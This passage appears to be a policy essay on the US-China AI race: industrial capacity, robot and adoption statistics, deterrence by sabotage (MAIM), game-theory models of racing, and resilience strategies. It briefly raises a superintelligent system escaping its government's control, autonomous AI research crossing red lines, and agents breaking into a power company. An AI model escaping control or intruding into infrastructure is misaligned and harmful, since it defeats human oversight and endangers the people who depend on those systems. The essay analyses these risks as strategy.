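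### What software needs from industry

While Ding's theory is about productivity, a second group of critics is more concerned with what a country can physically make. In *Breakneck* (2025), the technology analyst Dan Wang describes China as an engineering state, which tries to solve problems by building, and the United States as a lawyerly society, which is better at blocking things. As Henry Farrell summarises the argument in Programmable Mutter, China is building the physical technologies of the future, such as renewable energy, while America is preoccupied with virtual ones. Farrell adds that the United States could be in serious trouble if AGI disappoints and Washington has meanwhile held back renewable energy.

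Software becomes military or economic power only when it directs something. An AI can design a battery in an afternoon, but producing it requires a factory, electricity, and engineers who can find out why the first thousand batteries overheat. Wang puts great weight on the engineers' knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. A country loses the people who have this knowledge when it closes most of its battery plants.

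Munitions are the plainest example of how industry can outweigh a lead in models. Suppose country A has 1,000 missiles and its AI guides 60 per cent of them to their targets, while country B has 3,000 missiles and hits with only 30 per cent. A gets 600 hits and B gets 900. A would need an accuracy of 90 per cent to match B. The comparison changes if A's AI can find the few targets that matter most, or if the war ends before either side runs short of missiles. Industry therefore matters more in a long war.

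Control of materials can also give a country power without any fighting. In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths, metals that many high-technology products require. Farrell quotes a Foreign Affairs article in which he and Abraham Newman describe how the Trump administration softened its threats and hurried to make a deal. The United States had better AI models than China at the time, but they were little help in the dispute.

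### Open models and factory data

In March 2026, the commission that had asked Congress for an AGI programme in 2024 published a staff paper that gives much more weight to adoption and industry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China has a different theory of how to win at AI, through widespread use and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough. As a staff paper, it does not withdraw the commission's recommendation. But Luong suggests that American investment may be poorly suited to the competition she describes, and she wants Congress to consider something like the Genesis Mission for manufacturing and logistics.

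In her first loop, which involves software, a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, other developers adapt the model, and their improvements help everyone build the next one. DeepSeek, for example, avoided the cost of building a reasoning model from scratch by adapting one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 variants of Qwen to Hugging Face.

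The second loop takes place in factories. A manufacturer trains a small open model on pictures from its own production line so that it can spot defects. The manufacturer then improves the model with new pictures from each day's work, including some that the model got wrong. The better model can take on harder inspections, which produce more useful data. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras and AI improved quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 per cent, and the factory saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

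Small models connect the two loops, since the open developers supply them and the factories use them. Researchers at Nvidia argue that such models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest models. They can also run on less advanced chips. Luong concludes that American export controls, which mainly restrict the chips for training frontier models, barely affect the factory loop.

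The first loop is a weaker national advantage than the second, because anyone can download an open model. One partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz roughly estimated that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. If so, China's open models are also helping America adopt AI. Factory data are easier to keep within a country, and Luong notes that Chinese law restricts sending data abroad.

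The factory loop also has problems. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Pictures of faulty circuit boards may not help with inspecting aircraft engines, and competing manufacturers have little reason to share them. The Guangdong factory saved money, but it isn't clear from this example whether its data improved anyone else's model. Small models also depend partly on large ones. DeepSeek made several of its small models by distilling its much larger R1, so a country that fell far behind at the frontier would probably have worse small models before long. Luong makes a good case that the factory loop exists, but there is little evidence yet of how quickly it works.

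### How the two countries compare

Some of the available figures support a direct comparison and others do not.

| Measure | United States | China | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Private surveys only | No |
| People using AI, second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | Partly, as coverage of China was weaker |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | about 38,000 | 354,000 | Yes |
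| Industrial robots in use in 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | Yes |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 307 | 166 | Partly, as China's figure has changed greatly |
| Electricity generated in 2023 | Less than half of China's | about 9,500 terawatt-hours | Yes, but dated |
| Military use of AI | Fewer than half of Pentagon staff | No public count | No |

Survey results on business use differ too much to show which country is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares two surveys that cover both countries or their regions. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones said they used generative AI. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. The American figure from SAS is more than three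 times what the Census Bureau found well over a year later, so the two surveys must have covered different kinds of firms or used different questions.

Even the official American series on AI adoption has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau widened its survey question. The bureau had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), which would include a bakery that used a chatbot to answer emails. Results also depend on whether surveys ask firms or workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts adoption at about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025, but about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work that November.

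Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use AI, which Luong cites, are better for comparing the two countries, though she warns that the data on China are less robust. They put the United States well ahead. The Wire China also reports that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but notes that people can download open models and use them without being counted. China still has more users in total because its population is so large. CSIS calculated from an earlier Microsoft estimate that about 150 million working-age Chinese people used AI, compared with about 58 million Americans. The share is the better guide to how much AI changes a country's economy, while the total may matter more for how much data its companies can collect.

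China's lead in industrial robots is much clearer. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025 and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of those. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that collects these statistics, put American installations at about 38,000, roughly a ninth of China's total.

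Whether China has more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States depends on the estimate of China's workforce. In its yearbook, the International Federation of Robotics (2025) credited China with 567 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, far more than the United States. It now gives 166, a little over half the American figure. The new figure uses updated Chinese labour data, according to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*. With about two million robots in use, a density of 567 implies some 36 million manufacturing workers, and a density of 166 implies about 122 million.

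The United States has more robots per factory worker than China, but China has five times as many robots in total. Ding's theory gives more weight to robots per worker, because it is about how thoroughly a technology has spread. The total matters more for making drones or shells in a long war. Neither figure measures AI adoption directly, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and don't need AI.

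China generated almost 32 per cent of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS. It has about four times the population, so it still generates less per person. Extra electricity is very useful for making steel and aluminium, but less so for AI when chips are scarce. Luong notes that some Chinese provinces offered data centres up to half off their power bills, yet data centres there were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

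Adoption by the armed forces is the hardest kind to compare. Even the American figure includes anyone who has used AI at all, so an officer who summarises emails with it counts the same as one who plans air strikes with it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that Anthropic's Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. American forces' access to a frontier model in a real conflict therefore depended on a relationship that had broken down. Segal thinks China has an advantage because the Communist Party firmly controls Chinese companies. That should help the Chinese armed forces get the models they want, though it is little evidence that they use them well.

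### Whether a frontier lead could automate industry

Supporters of racing reply that if AGI can do the work of engineers and operate robots, a country could use its lead in models to build the industry it lacks. AI would design the factories, robots would build them, and those factories would make more robots. China's present advantage would then be no more lasting than Britain's lead in steamships. Segal makes a related point that if advanced AI can improve itself rapidly, countries trying to catch up with the two AI powers could fall so far behind that they can never close the gap, however well they adopt what others have built.

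The reply is right that a large industrial lead can disappear quickly if the country behind grows fast enough. Suppose the United States starts with 400,000 robots and doubles the number every year, while China starts with two million and adds 15 per cent a year. After three years the United States has 3.2 million and China about 3 million.

Getting started would be difficult. To double its stock of robots in the first year, the United States would have to install 400,000, more than ten times as many as in 2025. In the third year it would have to install 1.6 million. The whole world installed just over 600,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Someone has to make the first large batch, and much of the world's capacity to do so is in China, which also has a strong position in the rare earths used in many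 electric motors. Beijing would be unlikely to keep selling robots or rare earths to a rival that was openly trying to outgrow it.

AI could shorten the process even before new robots are built. It might redesign parts so that ordinary machine tools could make them, or talk untrained workers through skilled jobs over a headset. It could also get more from existing equipment, but doubling the output of every American robot would be like having 800,000 robots, still well short of China's two million. These improvements would be easier to copy than a new factory because they are mostly software.

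Automating industry therefore probably requires a lead of years, or a takeoff so fast that a six-month lead matters much more than it does now. Otherwise China could soon use similar AI in its much larger industrial base.

The United States can narrow the industrial gap more quickly by working with its allies. At the end of 2024 China had 43.5 per cent of the world's industrial robots. The United States had only 8.4 per cent, but together with Japan, South Korea and Germany it had 32.5 per cent. All three allies have more robots per worker than either the United States or China. Running American models in Korean and Japanese factories would combine software and industry years sooner than building a new American robot industry would, provided those governments were willing to depend on Washington for the models.

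## Whether racing makes conflict more likely

A country that falls behind in AI can copy its rival's models, build up its own industry, rely on its allies or attack its rival. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American laboratory was months away from a decisive advantage, they might try to destroy its data centres while they still could. American leaders might do the same if they feared that a Chinese laboratory was that close.

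### How a mistaken belief could start a war

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. The belief alone can motivate a preventive attack. Even if Fearon is right that a well-prepared nuclear force would survive AGI, that won't restrain a government that believes otherwise.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 per cent chance that an American project will let the United States dominate China. They think sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 5 per cent risk of starting a major war. If they consider domination and war equally bad, sabotage looks worthwhile, because it removes ten percentage points of risk and adds five. If they put the chance of domination from the same project at only 4 per cent, sabotage removes two points and adds five, so it no longer looks worthwhile.

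RAND has some evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are one of the few things that might stop a government from acting on a mistaken belief. However, people take risks in an exercise that they might not take in a real crisis.

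Fear of a rival's AGI would lead to war only if leaders also decided that attacking was a good idea. Mueller points out that they rarely do, even when they hate and fear each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964 but decided against it. China might also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case destroying American laboratories would be counterproductive.

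### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

The first approach is denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can guard its data centres, hide them, harden them or spread the work over many sites. It could also destroy a rival's means of attack in advance, though that might start the war it was trying to avoid. Denial is expensive, and most of the money must be spent before anyone knows whether an attack was likely. The attacker can choose among chip factories, power lines, software and individual researchers, and needs only one weak point. If attempts cost almost nothing, as with some cyberattacks, a low chance of success may not deter attackers.

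Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. This probably works well against a missile strike on American soil, because nobody could launch one anonymously and the United States has a large nuclear arsenal. It works less well against sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or bribing an engineer. The victim may not know who was responsible, and a threat of nuclear war over a ruined computer program is hard to believe. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI programme in return may not deter it either, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to accept damage to its own programme if the leader's better one was damaged too.

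Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. The United States could reassure them by sharing some technology, making its programme more open or even leaving its data centres vulnerable. But a country can break its promises, so he thinks such arrangements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides keep their promises.

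These approaches sometimes conflict. A data centre that is safe from Chinese missiles cannot also reassure China by being easy to destroy, and openness helps an attacker choose targets. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without hurting the others, such as backup capacity and better ways of tracing an attack. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is already nervous. That advice is hard to follow for a government whose officials compare their AI programmes to the Manhattan Project, although Mueller thinks companies seeking investment have more influence on what people believe.

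### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise behind racing also makes conflict more likely. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower any rival, China and Russia have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because if they could still deter the United States afterwards, superintelligence would not have given it a decisive advantage.

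Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race. Aschenbrenner instead wants the United States to have a clear lead so that it can be careful, but China may have the most reason to attack when the United States has such a lead.

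Even a project that avoided war could fail in two other ways. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control. If the government kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy could survive this concentration of power, particularly if the project had to be fast and secret.

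The argument is strongest against someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. But a national project can be justified as insurance even if the chance of that is small. If both governments think the chance is small, an American project would bring the United States less benefit but would also provoke China less. The worst case is that the United States builds the project as insurance and China sees it as a bid to rule the world.

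Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries should agree not to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to differ visibly from civilian AI, for example by using special hardware.

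Vaynman and Volpe describe the present situation better, since AI companies sell the same general models that they use in their own research. A secret government project might be easier to distinguish from commercial work, but a rule against such projects would do little about a company whose commercial model had begun to improve itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that rivals would try to stop a bid for dominance, and want to build a system of deterrence on that response. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

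*Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a Manhattan Project for AI. It argues that supporters of such a project assume rivals would do nothing while the United States built something that might dominate or destroy them. Satellites could detect the data centres, and China would have good reason to disable them before the work was finished.

Under MAIM, a state that fears a rival's project can respond in increasingly drastic ways:

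1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the work secretly, for example by using insiders or hackers to spoil a training run.
3. It openly attacks the computers, their cooling systems or nearby power plants by cyber means.
4. It destroys data centres with physical weapons.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves towards a wider war.

A government that expects rivals to disrupt its AI projects should see little point in trying to dominate the world with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because AI projects are large, visible and easy to disrupt. Gladstone's study of American data centres supports the claim that such projects are easy to disrupt.

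To keep the system stable, governments would have to tell one another which activities they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival concluded it had to attack soon or lose the chance. Later, governments might use AI systems to inspect one another's data centres and report whether they had found a violation, without revealing commercial secrets.

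Following the advice to build data centres in remote places would endanger fewer people, but it may also make the data centres more tempting to bomb. Mueller mentions that placing a likely target near civilians makes escalation more likely, which can make a threat of retaliation easier to believe.

### Whether the threat would work

Mueller criticised MAIM the same month with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, in the commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. They also doubted that the threat would deter states. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

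Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a country bidding for total power is the aggressor and a country that sabotages the bid is defending itself. They even say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. But China and the United States could each say this about the other's project, so accepting the principle might give both countries a justification for attacking.

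The answer on deterrence is more convincing. The threat of sabotage can work even if a government doesn't give up its project. If the threat forces the government to spend heavily on protection, the project slows down, and if it applies only to the most dangerous methods, the government has a reason to choose safer ones. A government that ignored several warnings and rejected talks would also reveal much about its intentions. However, the extra protection might make the project harder to sabotage later, when stopping it mattered most.

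A more serious problem is that a government might not notice a rival's sudden advance, as Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, pointed out. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR found much of the evidence ambiguous, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Counting chips may also be a poor guide, since models can take less computing power to train than outsiders expect.

Each side would also need to know what the other would not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI helps people. Cases between the two are harder to classify. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research. The share may pass 60 or 90 per cent while people still supervise. A Chinese official who waited for 100 per cent might act too late, but one who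 acted at 60 per cent might attack a company that had no intention of going further.

David Abecassis, a third critic, argued that recursion might take only days or weeks once it began, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts are for months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if recursion turned out to be faster. They add that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point, but a laboratory might cross a vague line on AI research without meaning to, whereas attackers know when they are taking down a power grid.

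Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a race would risk escalation with or without MAIM. They are mostly right, since intelligence agencies don't need a new doctrine to spy on data centres or prepare to disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say it doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing a project deters regardless. But anonymous sabotage makes accidents harder to distinguish from attacks. If a cooling system failed at an American data centre the week before an important training run, officials who expected Chinese sabotage might blame China even if the cause was a faulty valve.

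### When accelerating is each side's best choice

Two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to show when this happens. In the model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI.

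The first country to reach AGI receives a benefit *A* and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. Accelerating is therefore each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when:

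(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Abraham and colleagues do not put numbers into the model, so the ones here are only illustrative. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 12 (0.2 × 60), and the result depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 12.

| What the countries do | Payoff to your country if *c* is 5 | Payoff to your country if *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 70 | 70 |
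| Only your country accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

With a cost of 5, your country does better by accelerating than by being careful, whether the rival is careful (77 against 70) or accelerates (65 against 53). The rival reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 65 when both could have had 70 by being careful, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

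With a cost of 20, a country that trusts its rival to be careful should be careful too, because 70 is better than 62. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because 50 is better than 38. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Verification is much more useful here, since neither country wants to cheat if it is sure the other won't.

Which situation the countries are in can depend on their beliefs about AGI. If they think being first is worth 60 instead of 100, the left side falls from 12 to 4 (0.2 × 20), and even a shared cost of 5 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that AGI would not be decisive, or that haste is dangerous, could therefore make restraint easier.

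In a second version, the countries develop AI over many rounds and collect its ordinary benefits until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and *c* is 5, so that a country that accelerates alone gains 7 when AGI arrives (77 − 70). If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable only if it brings at least 0.8 more in ordinary benefits per round than accelerating alone (7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.8). If the chance is 50 per cent, caution must bring at least 7 more. Caution therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may not bring any extra benefits, since faster companies often earn more.

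The countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats. That threat can keep both careful if AGI is far enough away and if, in the meantime, they are better off when both are cautious than when both rush. Each country must also be able to detect the other's cheating in order to punish it.

The model's result depends heavily on several assumptions. It assumes that the countries are identical and agree about the benefits and dangers, but the United States and China may not agree. It also assumes that a second country joining a race adds no danger. In the example, if the added danger lowered the joining country's payoff by more than 12, that country would do better to stay careful even if its rival was already racing. The model also leaves out the possibility that following is better than leading, which some Chinese laboratories may believe.

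The model's main limitation on the question of war is that neither country can attack. Conflict enters only as part of the fixed cost *c*, so the model helps explain why governments might race but not whether one would bomb the other's data centres. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

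### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller published a different plan in April 2026. They want the United States to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, however quickly it comes, and to keep as many options open as possible for afterwards. Their plan does not try to win the race or slow it down. They took inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

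The AGI Rideout strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and American progress could continue. It would also develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons changed. If China suddenly had much better drones, for example, the United States would already be working on defences and have less reason to panic.

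This is mostly denial in Mueller's sense, and it conflicts with MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's most dangerous projects to remain vulnerable. Resilience is safer if governments are likely to misjudge each other, because it gives them less reason to attack on weak evidence, but vulnerability is safer if a project really is about to produce something that would dominate or destroy everyone else.

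Rideout also gives a reason to avoid a single national project. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. If the government moved the best researchers and chips to one or two sites, the models might be harder to steal, but the sites would be a much better target for an attack. Companies may not want to pay for backup sites, though, and the costs would grow if the government asked for protection against every kind of attack.

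Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan depends less on Chinese cooperation than the mutual restraint Mazarr proposes, which is an advantage while the American and Chinese governments distrust each other. However, resilience is not enough to persuade China that an American AGI would leave it alone.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps doubts that speed is the problem. She expects the greatest danger to come before AGI arrives, when each government knows that something important is happening but not how far along its rival is. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten that uncertain period.

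She also thinks AGI itself could make crises safer. Before imposing a blockade, a president might ask an AGI how Chinese leaders would interpret the move and how they would most likely respond. If both governments used similar simulations, they might misread each other less often. This requires AGI to predict political leaders well, which may be one of its hardest tasks. Mueller points out that many factors influence decisions about war and that there are few historical cases to learn from.

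Kreps wants speed to come with transparency. Governments could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the models themselves. She admits that a country that disclosed these could lose out if its rival did not. A government that believed the first to AGI would win everything would have a strong reason to hide what it had.

Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety. When he wrote, outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, though two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

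He is especially worried about a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that people cannot stop them. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He also fears that a government might attack if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers had years after 1945 to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

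Racing would reduce the total risk of war only if it shortened the period of danger by a larger factor than it raised the risk in each year. Ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war each year carry a total risk of about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Two years at 5 per cent each carry almost the same risk (1 − 0.95²).

Recent events favour Brundage. AI has advanced much faster than Kreps assumed, but without the openness she wanted, because the leading American laboratories keep their strongest models private. If agents like those in the Hugging Face incident broke into a power company in China during a crisis, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate American attack. Kreps could fairly reply that secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, so her case for transparency is stronger than her case for speed.

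### A more hawkish critic

Not everyone who doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance favours restraint. In his CNAS report, Stokes recommends that the US government run exercises on when it should intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

Such an exercise could make an attack less likely, because officials might discover that they did not know which data centres to target or that China could rebuild them within a year. But if Beijing heard about the exercise, it might harden its own projects or plan to strike first. The RAND exercises suggest that the results would also depend heavily on what participants believed about AGI. Planners would be wise to run the same crisis twice, once with AGI as a decisive weapon and once with it as a useful technology that China would probably copy.

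### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrow rule that people, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. The rule didn't require either country to slow down its companies or reveal how its models worked.

Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in May 2026, and by September AI was at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. China's government responded with hostility to Amodei's pacing proposal and has drafted its own controls on AI exports, which suggests that the talks will be difficult.

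Brundage thinks the United States and China are most likely to agree on human control of AI, on stopping terrorists and smaller states from stealing the most capable models, and on preventing AI from helping people make biological weapons. They could begin with joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Neither country would have to give up the race to do any of this.

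The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on limits to the most advanced research than on reporting serious AI accidents. To limit research, the United States would have to give up some of its lead or ask China to remain behind, and both would need a way to detect cheating. A reporting agreement would at least let American officials ask Beijing about a failed data centre, or Chinese officials ask Washington about a hacked power company, before deciding that it was an attack.
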